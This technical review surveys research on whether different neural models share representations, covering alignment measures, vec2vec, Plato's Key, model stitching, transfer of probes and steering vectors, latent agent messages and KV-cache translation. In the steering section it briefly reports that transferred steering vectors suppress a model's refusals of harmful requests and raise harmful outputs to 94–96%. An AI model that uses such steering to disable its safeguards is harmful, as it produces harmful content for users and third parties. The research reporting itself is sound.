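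Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and deep networks tend towards simple solutions. They also prove convergence in an idealised world where each event produces exactly one image and one caption, and no two events share either. A contrastive learner, which trains by telling observations that occur close together from those that do not, ends up with dot products of the form

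⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)·P(b))] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability of observing a and b close together. Describing events in words instead of pictures does not change how often they occur together. A learner trained on captions therefore arrives at the same dot products as one trained on images, up to the constant.

Real captions leave out most of what an image shows, and no photograph can convey a statement such as "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not cover these cases and expect the missing information to limit convergence.

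### Weak agreement between images and text

Huh's group left open whether 0.16 indicates strong alignment or major differences. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue for major differences. With only 1,024 items, an item may have the same neighbour in two models because the collection contains nothing closer. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, the score between text and image models for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of text models and pairs of image models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. Agreement between text and images survived only when the neighbourhood grew with the collection, to 1% of all items. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. When they measured ability by reasoning and knowledge tests, the newest of the 55 language models they tested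 also departed from the earlier trend of better models aligning more closely with vision.

Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute the broken trend largely to poor captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between general knowledge and alignment with vision was 0.46 on the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 on careful human descriptions. It was still 0.59 after they cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length, so the trend does not depend on long captions. On the better captions, the alignment score passed 0.3. That is not weak by the standard of CLIP, which was trained specifically to match images with text and scored lower.

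But Herbst and colleagues also used samples of 1,024, so their reply does not address the collapse in large collections. Koepke's group had also tried richer captions, and the gains stopped once captions reached 100 to 250 words.

Agreement between two text models is more relevant to transfer between language models. On the same Wikipedia data, Herbst's group measured agreement of about 0.5 between Qwen3-8B and a text-embedding model, compared with at most 0.14 between Qwen3-8B and a vision model.

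### Shared training data

Models may also agree because their developers trained them on much the same internet text. Koepke and colleagues would expect overlapping data to produce the broad agreement between images and captions.

*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) gives a partial answer by comparing models that each learned a single language. The researchers took a sentence's state in one model and searched for the state of its translation in another. They found the right translation 0.2% of the time without alignment and 88.7% of the time after one Procrustes rotation. The models cannot have got their common structure from reading the same sentences, but English and French texts often describe the same events, and some are translations of each other. Bansal's group had reduced the overlap in data by training image classifiers on separate sets of images, and could still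 stitch them together.

Huh's hypothesis holds that models converge because their data come from one world, so it allows their training data to overlap. Overlap is a stronger objection to the claim that models converge on the truth, because it could produce a common structure while spreading the same mistakes to every model. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) separates the questions of whether a common structure exists, whether it is growing and whether it represents the world accurately. A map between two models can work whatever made them similar, but if they are similar because they share data, success with two general-purpose models is weak evidence that a map would work between models trained on very different texts.

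### Sensitivity to the measure

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger models can look more similar for purely statistical reasons. CKA is above zero even for unrelated representations, and this baseline rises with the number of dimensions relative to the number of inputs. Depth can also raise the score, because researchers usually report the best score over all pairs of layers, and having more pairs makes a high score by chance more likely. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, while two 48-layer models have 2,304.

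The correction is to shuffle one model's inputs so that the pairs no longer match, then recompute the score many times, repeating the search for the best layers each time. The spread of shuffled scores gives a threshold τ that unrelated models would rarely exceed. The calibrated score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if the raw score s is below τ. With a threshold of 0.30, for example, a raw CKA of 0.40 becomes 0.14.

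Calibration reduced the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. The models' representations became more alike in which inputs were neighbours, but not in the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They present it as a refinement, since a shared overall geometry would imply shared neighbourhoods but not the reverse.

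Koepke's group disputes the word "local", because ten neighbours out of 1,024 amount to a broad category. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that the rival hypotheses rest on measures that differ in strength, numbers of samples and neighbours, layers, and calibration. The dispute is therefore partly about what should count as the same representation, a question that better measurement cannot settle. None of these scores test whether one model can use another's states.

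### Translating without paired texts

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a stronger version of the hypothesis on text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for search and similar tasks. If two models arrange their vectors in the same shape, a researcher should be able to line up the shapes without knowing which vectors represent the same text, much as one could match two unlabelled maps of the same cities by the pattern of dots.

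Their system, vec2vec, trains on a million embeddings from each model, computed from different texts. Small networks carry each model's embeddings into a common space and back out into either model's own. Training combines four requirements:

- A second set of networks, trained to tell translated embeddings from real ones, should fail to do so.
- An embedding translated to the other model and back should return to where it started.
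- An embedding taken into the common space and back to its own model should also come back unchanged.
- Translation should preserve the dot products between texts.

The table gives the average cosine similarity between the translated embedding and the correct one, and how often the correct embedding was the closest to the translation among 8,192 candidates. The training data consisted of questions and Wikipedia answers.

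| Translation | Test texts | Cosine | Correct match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite → GTR | Questions and answers | 0.80 | 99% |
| GTE → GTR | Questions and answers | 0.75 | 91% |
| GTR → GTE | Medical records | 0.84 | 12% |
| GTR → E5 | Medical records | 0.82 | 1% |
| Granite → CLIP | Questions and answers | 0.78 | 35% |
| GTE → CLIP | Questions and answers | 0.62 | 0% |

Without translation, GTE and GTR embeddings of the same text have a cosine of about 0.04, so the first two results are strong evidence that some models' embeddings can be mapped to each other without paired data. The method is much less reliable on unfamiliar text and with CLIP. GTR → E5 also had a higher cosine than GTE → GTR but almost never identified the right medical record, so a high cosine can be misleading.

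Vec2vec needs a lot of data. With 50,000 GTE embeddings instead of a million, it still found 81% of the matches between GTE and GTR, but with 10,000 it found 1%. Training was unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it from several starting points and kept the best result. Most of the models were small, with 109 to 278 million parameters. Vec2vec also translates a single vector per text, which is far simpler than the states that a language model keeps for every token and layer.

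### Plato's Key

In *Plato's Key*, a post from Stanford's Hazy Research group dated 25 November 2026, Cheng, Liu and colleagues tested whether one language model can use another's state in place of its own. A target model given "The capital of Germany is" answers "Berlin". They took the source model's hidden state at the word "France", mapped it, and substituted it for the target's state at "Germany" at a single layer. The transfer succeeded if the target then answered "Paris". They call the swapped state a "key" because later layers use it to look up the answer, but it is an activation, not one of the keys in the attention cache.

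The map is the Procrustes formula above, with one rotation and one scale factor. They fitted it separately for each pair of models, on fewer than 5,000 facts that both models could recall. The 12 models, which came from eight families and had 1.5 to 27 billion parameters, formed 20 source–target pairs. The full set of 8,800 facts covered 16 relations, such as capitals and authors. No subject appeared in both the training and test facts, and a third set of facts was used to choose the layers.

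Transfer accuracy ranged from 34% to 46%, with a median of 41%. Random rotations and other controls reached at most 2.2%. When Cheng and colleagues swapped in the target's own state for "France", the median was 55%, so even a perfect map would not have reached 100%. One likely reason is that information about Germany has already passed to later words in the prompt at earlier layers.

More flexible maps seldom did better. The table shows in how many of the 20 pairs each alternative differed significantly from the rotation.

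| Alternative map | Better | No significant difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| Ridge regression, rescaled | 4 | 13 | 3 |
| Small trained network | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| Rotation with least-squares scale | 0 | 7 | 13 |

Ridge regression is a least-squares fit with a penalty on large weights. When the fit is imperfect, least squares produces vectors that are too short, because shorter predictions lower the average error. Most of ridge regression's disadvantage disappeared once its output vectors had the right length, which suggests that length mattered more than the restriction to a rotation.

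A rotation could have done worse. As *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) explains, ordinary next-token training determines a representation only up to an invertible linear map, which can stretch and shear as well as rotate. In that paper's tests, which used mapped vectors to steer a model's output, a rotation achieved 81% to 92% of the effect of the best linear map. In Plato's Key, a rotation between just 256 directions per model kept a median of 74% of the full rotation's accuracy.

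These results support interchangeability in use, though only for a single state and for simple facts. In the main experiment, the target could already recall the answer, and the source's state supplied the subject to look up. Cheng's group also tested "dark memories", facts that the target stores but fails to recall. A mapped state from the source recovered 18% of them, compared with 1.1% or less for the controls, according to EconoTimes' *Stanford Team Uses Plato's Key to Transfer AI Signals* (2026). Cheng and colleagues infer from this that recall can fail even when the knowledge is in the weights, because the state is a poor key for retrieving it. That explanation requires the source's state to identify only the subject. If the source has already linked "France" to "Paris" by the layer in question, the state may also transfer part of the answer.

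## Moving activations between language models

Plato's Key used a rotation to carry one state from a source model to a target model at one layer. Researchers have used similar maps to carry messages between AI agents, the states of whole texts, and directions that represent concepts. Single directions have transferred best so far, and a target usually does worse when it has to work from the source's complete states.

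### Fitting and using a map

Most of these methods follow the same steps:

1. Choose a layer in each model. A common rule is to match relative depth, so that layer 16 of 32 goes with layer 24 of 48.
2. Run both models on the same text and record their activations for each token.
3. Fit an affine map, which multiplies the source state by a matrix M and adds a constant vector b, so that the result is as close as possible to the target state.
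4. Run the target on a new prompt. At the chosen layer, either replace its state with the mapped one or add the mapped vector to it.

Replacement discards what the target has computed for that token so far, while addition keeps it. The system in *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* uses addition and initializes its maps to zero, so the target at first behaves exactly as it would alone.

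A language model has a separate state for every token, unlike an image classifier. The map converts each token's state separately, so 1,000 tokens of unlabeled text supply 1,000 training pairs. But the target model's later layers attend across the mapped states, so an error in one token's state can affect the tokens after it.

If the models use different tokenizers, the researcher also has to decide which tokens correspond. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) matches each target token to the first source token that ends at the same character or later. If the target splits "7314" into "73" and "14" while the source keeps it whole, both target tokens get the source's state for "7314". The map then has to predict the target's state after "73" from a source state that already contains "14".

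The test of success is also stricter for language models. Smith's group showed that a stitch between image classifiers can succeed by passing on a few clusters, one for each class. A language model has to spread probability over tens of thousands of tokens at every position, so that shortcut should work less well.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, measured how well stitched language models predict text. The two models in each of their three pairs came from the same family and shared a tokenizer. The loss below is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so lower is better.

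| Pair | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller → larger | Larger → smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

All six hybrids predicted text worse than the smaller model did alone, though one almost matched it. Joining the lower layers of Gemma 2B to the upper layers of Gemma 9B raised the loss by 0.92 nats compared with the 9B model alone, so the right token typically received about 40% as much probability. Chen and colleagues consider the hybrids' losses close enough to the originals to show that the models share features, but these losses are poor evidence that a hybrid could replace either model. Better affine maps may exist, because Chen's group fitted theirs by least squares on the states, a method that Csiszárik's group had found can miss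 maps that work. Chen's group did not train on the next-token loss because that would have required running gradients through the target's upper layers.

### Sparse autoencoders, probes and steering vectors

These maps were mainly meant to transfer tools for analysing models. One such tool is the sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds each activation from a few feature vectors in a large learned dictionary. Training one for a large model takes a lot of compute, so Chen and colleagues adapted one from a smaller model.

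With states written as rows, the encoder computes feature strengths f = σ(h·Wₑ + bₑ), where σ sets most of them to zero, and the decoder returns f·W_d + b_d. To use this on the larger model, one can map its state down with h·P↓ + b↓, apply the autoencoder, and map the result back up with h·P↑ + b↑. Because both maps are affine, these steps merge into a new autoencoder with the weights

Wₑ′ = P↓Wₑ, bₑ′ = b↓Wₑ + bₑ, W_d′ = W_dP↑, b_d′ = b_dP↑ + b↑

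The transferred autoencoder reconstructs activations poorly but is a good starting point for training. From Gemma 2B to 9B, it left up to 42% of the variance unexplained, partly because it can use only as many independent directions as the smaller model has, 2,304 instead of 3,584. But when Chen's group began training from a transferred autoencoder on Pythia 160M, they reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% less computation than from a random start. That figure includes the computation for fitting the maps, but not for collecting activations or training the first autoencoder. With small dictionaries, fitting the maps took more computation than it saved.

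Chen and colleagues tested which features transfer badly by having a language model rewrite sentences with the same structure but a different subject. For example, a sentence about buying fruit became one about fostering animals. They classed features that responded to every version, such as one for the last comma in a list, as structural and the rest as semantic. Structural features transferred fairly consistently between the two GPT-2 models, while some semantic features transferred very well and others hardly at all. They suggest that larger models use their extra dimensions for increasingly specific meanings, though they measured only how well a feature's estimated effects correlated between the two models.

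Probes and steering vectors each use a single direction. The dot product of a probe and a state gives a score for a concept, such as whether a statement is true. Adding a steering vector to the state during generation pushes the output towards a concept. Researchers usually compute the vector by subtracting the average state for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it.

Steering vectors and probes need different maps, as Sadeghi and Becker (2026) explain in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. Suppose the target stores every source state (a, b) as (2a, b). The steering vector (1, 1) then becomes (2, 1), but the probe (1, 1), which computes a + b, has to become (½, 1) to give the same score. In general, a steering vector is multiplied by the source-to-target matrix, and a probe by the transpose of the target-to-source matrix. The steering rule omits the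 map's constant term because a steering vector is a difference between activations, so the constant cancels. If the map is a rotation, as in Procrustes alignment, both rules give the same result.

#### Within one family

In Chen's tests on eight datasets, a probe transferred from Pythia 70M to Pythia 160M classified text about as accurately as one trained on Pythia 160M. Steering vectors meant to make Gemma answer in another language were less consistent, working well for some languages and poorly for others. They tended to work better for common languages.

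Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) proposed a general explanation for such results in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*. They hypothesized that if two models share a tokenizer and training data, an affine map connects their states at suitable layers. They treat each model's states as a projection of a larger feature space that both models share. A map can then take the source's states back into the shared space and project them into the target's state space, but it cannot recover information that the source's projection left out.

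One experiment mapped steering vectors from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B. A mapped vector suppressed the 9B model's refusals of harmful requests about as well as a vector computed in the 9B model. On a set of multiple-choice tasks, the two kinds of vector had strongly correlated effects.

Another of their tests provides much weaker evidence. Bello and colleagues used least squares to predict the 16,384 feature vectors of a Gemma 2B autoencoder from those of a Gemma 9B one. They took the error of about 114 as strong evidence of a linear relation. But if the feature vectors have length 1, as they usually do, two unrelated dictionaries of these sizes would give an error of about √(16,384 − 3,584) = 113, because the fit has 3,584 free weights for each coordinate it predicts. The random matrices they used for comparison gave larger errors, but the error also depends on the size of a matrix's entries.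 The support for the hypothesis therefore comes from the steering results.

#### Across families

*Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) mapped vectors for eleven concepts between Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen2's mapped harmfulness vector raised Llama 2's share of harmful outputs from 0% to 96%, as much as Llama 2's own vector did. On two-option questions where one option expressed the concept, steering without the map or with a random matrix in its place usually brought the target model's probability for that option to roughly 50%, whatever it had been without steering.

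But they fitted each map on the same texts that defined the vector. If there are fewer texts than numbers in a source state, least squares can usually reproduce the target's states for those texts exactly. For seven of the eleven concepts, the steering vector is a difference between average states over those texts, so an exact fit would return the target's own vector even if the two models had nothing in common.

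A fairer test used maps fitted on texts about a different concept. The harmfulness vector from Qwen2 still made 94% of Llama 2's outputs harmful, but in the other five source–target pairs, transferred vectors made only 32% to 64% of outputs harmful. The target models' own vectors made 88% to 100% harmful. A transferred vector for fear had almost no effect in five of the six pairs. The maps therefore generalise across concepts, but not reliably.

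Sadeghi and Becker avoided the problem by fitting their maps on Wikipedia sentences unrelated to the concepts. They mapped between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B in all six directions, and tested truthfulness and sentiment. Mapped probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target's own probes. Mapped steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the target's own vectors, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 cases. Some of that gap arises because the target's own probes were nearly perfect, which makes small losses look smaller, but the probes still did better in nine cases on a measure without this ceiling.

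These maps explained only 13% to 47% of the variance in the target's states on the concept texts. A map can evidently transfer a useful direction even when it leaves most of this variance unexplained.

*VERS* (2026) found a similar contrast within the Qwen3 family. A steering direction from the 1.7B model, mapped into models of up to 235 billion parameters, shortened their reasoning and reduced expressions of doubt at every size tested. A tool that describes a state in words and rebuilds it from the description transferred less well, recovering 33% to 39% of the variance in the larger models' states, compared with 63% in the 1.7B model's states.

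### Activations as messages

An activation can also carry information from a particular text that a model has processed. In *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, Ramesh and Li (2025) first tested this with two copies of the same model, so they needed no map between the copies' activations. They told one copy that Alice was at the Acropolis of Athens and asked the other which country she was in. After layer 26, they replaced the second copy's last-token state with the first copy's.

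With Llama 3.1 8B, the second copy answered correctly 83% of the time, compared with 2% without a message, 77% with a written message and 86% when a single copy read both texts. Adding or averaging the two states gave about 70%. The second copy never saw the location, so information must have passed to it from the first copy.

The benchmark results are harder to interpret. Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B both processed the same question, and the smaller model sent its state to the larger. On a high-school psychology test, the 8B model's accuracy rose from 65% to 85%, although the 3B model scored only 30% alone. Ramesh and Li overwrote 3,072 of the receiver's 4,096 numbers with the sender's, without using a map, much like copying A's state into B in the toy example.

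They suggest that the two models' states are similar enough for this to work. The disturbance may instead have changed how the receiver phrased its answers. The 3B model alone scored 0% on a four-option law test, where guessing would give 25%, so the scoring probably marked many answers wrong because of their form. A learned map should help if the state's content matters, but it raised accuracy on four of the seven benchmarks and lowered it on three. Sending the state for an unrelated question would help distinguish the two explanations.

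*Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents Interlat, a system that sends longer messages and includes such a control. The sender writes a plan and keeps its last-layer state for each token. A trained adapter converts these states, and the receiver takes them as input in place of the embeddings of the plan's words. Du's group also fine-tunes the receiver to give the right response, to behave differently when it gets states from another task, and to stay close to what it would do with the plan in words.

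The table shows the percentage of household tasks that a Qwen2.5 7B receiver completed in ALFWorld, a simulated environment.

| Message | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All of the plan's states | 70.5 | 65.4 |
| Eight compressed states | 66.4 | 60.5 |
| States from another task | 61.4 | 61.9 |
| None | 62.1 | 62.2 |
| None, but fine-tuned on written plans | 67.1 | 64.9 |

The receiver used the content of the states, since states from another task did not help, although its training had rewarded it for telling matching states from mismatched ones. Its advantage over fine-tuning on written plans was about three points on familiar tasks and half a point on new ones. With enough training on the receiving side, the sender and receiver could come from different model families. A Llama 3.1 8B receiver scored 71.0% and 71.4% with states from Qwen2.5 7B, slightly better than with states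 from a Llama sender.

Du and colleagues compressed the message by training a sender to produce eight states instead of several hundred. This cut the time to generate a message from 9.2 seconds to 0.2. On new tasks, however, the receiver did slightly worse with the compressed message than with no message.

### Generating text with a stitched model

*StitchLLM* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) generates whole answers using the lower layers of one model and the upper layers of another. It is meant to fill the gaps between the model sizes that developers release, such as Llama's 8B and 70B. A stitching layer converts the states passed between the two models, for example from 4,096 numbers to 2,048. Training this layer on the next-token loss, with both models frozen, takes less than six GPU-hours.

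In such a system, the activations for every generated token pass through the stitch, and an error there can affect the tokens that follow. The source model also has to keep running throughout generation, because its layers must process each new token and maintain their own KV cache.

Hybrids with a larger model at the bottom and a smaller one on top kept more of the original performance than hybrids with the smaller model at the bottom, which did worse than the models they came from. Mixing model families also reduced performance. Llama 2 7B worked much better with the upper layers of TinyLlama, which follows the Llama 2 design, than with those of Llama 3.2 1B. Hu and colleagues report that answers were 8% more accurate on average than those of existing serving systems under real patterns of cloud traffic.

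Where two models are joined also matters. *KLAS* (2026) chooses the point by comparing the next-token predictions that simple probes make from each layer. A 1.4B hybrid of Llama 3.2 1B and 3B joined this way scored 0.593 on a measure of word overlap with reference answers, while a 1.6B hybrid joined at a point chosen by counting layers scored 0.576.

Gorbett and Jana joined the models after the source's last layer. An affine map converts the source's final state, and the target supplies only the matrix that scores the vocabulary. Qwen2.5 7B answered 68 of 100 multiple-choice knowledge questions correctly with Llama 3 8B's output matrix, compared with 70 for Qwen alone and 58 for Llama alone. Llama with Qwen's output matrix answered 48 correctly, so the source's ability mattered more than the target's.

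Across 34 pairs, the quality of longer answers correlated strongly (0.90) with how often the two tokenizers split text in the same places. Source models with fewer than four billion parameters did poorly. Linear maps failed almost completely at early and middle layers and worked only at the last one or two. Gorbett and Jana conclude that the models share a way of representing their output, but that this is not evidence of shared reasoning. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, however, steering vectors transferred between model families at middle layers. The two findings are compatible because steering changes one direction in a state that the target model has computed itself, while stitching replaces the whole state.

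## Translating a cache between models of one family

A stitched model needs the source's layers for every token it generates. Cache translation needs the source only to read the prompt. Suppose that Qwen3-14B has handled a long conversation and a router sends the next turn to Qwen3-32B. The larger model would normally have to prefill the whole conversation, although the smaller one has already read it. A translator f instead computes

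Ĉ_T = f(C_S)

where C_S is the source's cache and Ĉ_T is an estimate of the cache that the target would have built. The target then answers from Ĉ_T as if it had read the conversation itself.

A cache holds keys and values but no scores for the next token, so the target model has to process at least one token itself to get them. Kvedaras and Rasymas leave the prompt's last token out of the translation. The target runs that token through its layers, attending to the translated entries, and starts decoding from the result.

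Translating the cache saves time because prefill runs every token through all of the target's layers. The computation this takes grows with the length of the conversation and the size of the target. Serving software can keep a model's cache between turns, but this helps only the model that built the cache. A written summary takes less time to prefill than the full history, but it leaves things out. For each token, a translator needs only two matrix multiplications per target layer, one for the keys and one for the values.

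*KV Prediction for Improved Time to First Token* (2024) presented an early version of the idea. A small auxiliary model read the prompt and produced an approximate cache for a base model, which then generated the answer alone. With the same amount of computation before the first token, accuracy on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA was 15% to 50% higher, in relative terms, than the baselines'. Later methods trained a neural network for each pair of models or required both models to have the same architecture. In August 2026, Heo and colleagues at NVIDIA tested whether ordinary regression would be enough.

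### Regression from one cache to another

The experiments used six pairs of models from three families: Qwen3, Meta's Llama 3.1, and Mistral's Ministral 3. Models in a family share a tokenizer, so the 500th key in each cache belongs to the same token. In all six pairs, both models also have eight key-value heads of 128 numbers in each layer, but they differ in their number of layers.

Fitting a translator takes four steps:

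1. Run both models on 500 passages of 1,024 tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and save both caches. Keeping every fourth token leaves about 128,000 examples for each head.
2. Undo the RoPE rotation of the keys. The position of each key is known, so turning it back by the same angles recovers the unrotated key exactly. Values need no such step.
3. Choose the source layers. For each target layer, predict its keys and values from each source layer in turn, rank the source layers by R² and keep the best k.
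4. For each target head, join the keys from all heads of the k chosen layers into one long vector, and fit a linear map from that vector to the head's own key. Fit a second map in the same way for the values.

Let each row of X hold the source's long vector for one token and each row of Y the target head's key or value for the same token, with the averages subtracted from both. Ridge regression then gives the weights directly:

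W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

With λ = 0, this is ordinary least squares. The fit includes the penalty λ because the chosen source layers store similar information. If two inputs are almost equal, least squares may give one a weight of 1,000 and the other a weight of −999. These weights nearly cancel on the texts used for fitting but magnify any small difference between the inputs on new text.

Heo and colleagues set λ to 0.01. They tested the penalty's effect on translation from Qwen3-14B to Qwen3-32B with HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most sensible ending to a passage. Removing the penalty changed accuracy by only 0.1 points, but raising λ to 1 lowered it by 16 points.

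To translate the keys of a new prompt, the mapper removes the source's rotation, applies the weights and adds the target's rotation:

K̂(t) = [K_S(t)·R_S(t)⁻¹·W + b]·R_T(t)

Here K_S(t) is the row of source keys for the token at position t, R_S(t) and R_T(t) are the two models' rotations at that position, and b is a constant that restores the averages.

When Heo and colleagues left out the last rotation, Qwen3-32B's accuracy on MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge, fell from 78% to 26%, about the level of guessing. But a map that they fitted and used on rotated keys throughout did almost as well as the full method (77.7% against 78.1%). They remove the rotation because fitting a map on rotated keys covers only positions up to 1,024. The comparison used short prompts, so it did not test the advantage on longer ones, which is inferred from the method's design.

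#### The size of the map

For the transfer from Qwen3-14B to Qwen3-32B, k is 8. Each target head therefore takes in 8 layers × 8 heads × 128 = 8,192 numbers and produces 128. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers of eight heads, and keys and values need separate maps:

2 × 64 layers × 8 heads × 8,192 × 128 = 1,073,741,824 weights

The map takes up 4 GB, which is large for a linear map but only about 3% of the size of the target model. Each token passes through about one billion weights instead of 32 billion, which accounts for most of the time saved.

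The maps for the six pairs had between 1.0 and 3.4 billion weights, and each took 47 to 87 minutes to fit on eight H100 GPUs. Since a map works in only one direction, a service that switches freely among five models would need 20 maps, which would take up about 131 GB at the average size. The service could keep them in ordinary memory or on disk and load them when needed.

*CacheBridge* (2026) shrinks the map by restricting each target head to reading one head in each chosen source layer, usually the one with the same number. With eight heads per layer and the same k, this divides the number of weights by eight, to about 134 million for the Qwen3 pair. There is some evidence for this pairing of heads. In the maps that Kvedaras and Rasymas fitted between Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, same-numbered heads had a share of 0.237, compared with 0.125 expected by chance.

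#### How much the map explains

The table shows how well the maps from Qwen3-14B fit the cache of Qwen3-32B, averaged over the target's layers.

| Source layers used for each target layer | R² for keys | R² for values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| All 40 | 0.85 | 0.76 |

Using several source layers helps a great deal, so the information in one target layer must be spread over several source layers. Values are harder to predict than keys.

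Heo and colleagues computed these figures on the same texts they used for fitting, which inflates the results more for larger maps. With the 40,960 inputs from all 40 layers and 128,000 tokens, plain least squares would explain about 32% of the variance even if the two caches were unrelated. With eight layers, it would explain only about 6%. Much of the apparent gain from eight layers to 40 may therefore be overfitting.

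The choice of layers also mattered in *BridgeKV* (2026), which translates the cache of Llama 3.2 3B for the 1B model. Matching layers in order gave an F1 score (word overlap with the reference answer) of 53.8 on questions about stories, and giving each target layer a weighted mix of source layers raised it to 63.2.

### Accuracy and speed

Heo and colleagues tested the translated caches on four multiple-choice tests (ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and MMLU) and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems where the model writes out a solution. The first three columns of figures below show average accuracy over the five tests, in percent, calculated from their results for each test. The last column is a ratio calculated after subtracting the score for guessing.

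| Source → target | Source alone | Target alone | Target with translated cache | Average retention | Retention above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B → 32B | 76.5 | 78.2 | 76.1 | 97.6 | 96.3 |
| Qwen3 8B → 32B | 72.8 | 78.2 | 67.6 | 87.5 | 80.7 |
| Ministral 3B → 8B | 65.6 | 72.2 | 53.7 | 76.2 | 65.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B → 70B | 63.7 | 76.0 | 54.6 | 72.8 | 62.9 |
| Ministral 3B → 14B | 65.6 | 76.1 | 32.4 | 44.2 | 14.7 |
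| Ministral 8B → 14B | 72.2 | 76.1 | 30.4 | 41.6 | 11.1 |

The best pair's 98% retention is a strong result for a method with no gradient training. But retention compares the target only with itself, so it doesn't measure whether switching models is better than staying with the source. In all six pairs, the target with a translated cache was less accurate on average than the source alone.

Much of that shortfall comes from GSM8K, where the target has to generate its answer. On the four multiple-choice tests, Qwen3-32B with a translated cache beat Qwen3-14B by half a point and Qwen3-8B by a tenth of a point. If it had read the questions itself, it would have beaten them by two and six points, respectively. The Llama and Ministral targets did worse than their sources even on these four tests.

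The method could still be useful for handing a conversation to a larger model. In these tests the source model processed the question as well as everything before it, but in a conversation the target could process the user's latest message itself and would need the translated cache only for the history. A service may also switch to a smaller model to save money, without expecting better answers. Still, the results give little reason to think that a larger model using a smaller one's translated cache keeps its full advantage over the smaller model on text it has not processed itself.

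Heo and colleagues chose k for each pair by its accuracy on some of the same tests, which could have inflated the results. On three tests not used to choose k, the first four pairs in the table retained 97% to 100%, and the last two retained 64% and 59%. The selection therefore did not cause the division between good and bad pairs. Two of the three tests, PIQA and ARC-Easy, were easier than those used to choose k, so the higher percentages do not mean that the maps work better on new tasks.

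Fitting the maps required little text. Fitting the Qwen3 14B → 32B map on 50 passages instead of 500 lowered accuracy on HellaSwag by only 1.6 points. The kind of text mattered more. A map fitted on programming examples lost 5.2 points on HellaSwag and 6.7 on WinoGrande, but nothing on MMLU.

R² did not predict which pairs would fail. Its correlation with retention on HellaSwag was −0.20 for keys across 12 tests, which covered the six pairs in both directions. Replacing the linear map with a small neural network raised HellaSwag retention above 90% for the two failing pairs, which is consistent with the warning in *BridgeKV* that a single linear map cannot correct nonlinear mismatches.

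The speedup was largest for long prompts and large targets. Heo and colleagues measured the following times for translating a cache from Qwen3 14B to Qwen3 32B on eight H100 GPUs.

| Prompt length (tokens) | Translation (ms) | Target's own prefill (ms) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 14 | 62 | 4× |
| 8,192 | 68 | 1,155 | 17× |
| 32,768 | 278 | 6,975 | 25× |

Across all the model pairs and lengths that Heo and colleagues timed, translation was between 2.7 and 25 times as fast as prefill. The speedup was at most 7.6 times when translating from a larger model to a smaller one, because a small target can process the prompt quickly. Their timings exclude transferring the finished cache to the process that runs the target and loading the map, which they estimate takes 80 to 480 milliseconds whenever a pair of models comes into use.

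### Why a close fit is not enough

A key affects the target only through its dot products with queries, so a small error in it can do more harm than a large one. Suppose a query is (0, 2) and the native key for "7314" is (8, 1), so their score is 2. One map predicts the key (8, 0), with a squared error of 1. Another predicts (5, 1), with a squared error of 9. The first prediction is better under least squares, but it changes the score to 0, while the second leaves it at 2. If the only other token has a score of 0, "7314" receives 88% of the attention with its native key or the second prediction, but only 50% with the first.

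Fitting each layer separately also fails to account for how errors accumulate across layers. When the target decodes a token, the information read from one layer's cache affects the token's queries in the next layer. Small errors in many layers can therefore add up to a large change in the output, even though the regression minimises the error of each layer on its own.

Csiszárik's group had found a similar problem when stitching image classifiers. Further training on the task improved the stitched network, but R² fell. KV-Lingo, a method that Castin, Sakamoto and colleagues published in 2026, also uses further training to translate caches. It first fits the maps in closed form, then trains them on the target model's output.

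### KV-Lingo

Kvedaras and Rasymas, who replicated KV-Lingo in November 2026, describe its two stages. The first fits one linear map for the keys and one for the values of each target layer, using all the heads of the chosen source layers. The NVIDIA method fits the heads one by one, but the difference is smaller than it appears. In that method, all heads in a target layer share the same inputs, and regression computes each output number independently, so fitting the heads separately gives the same weights as fitting the whole layer at once.

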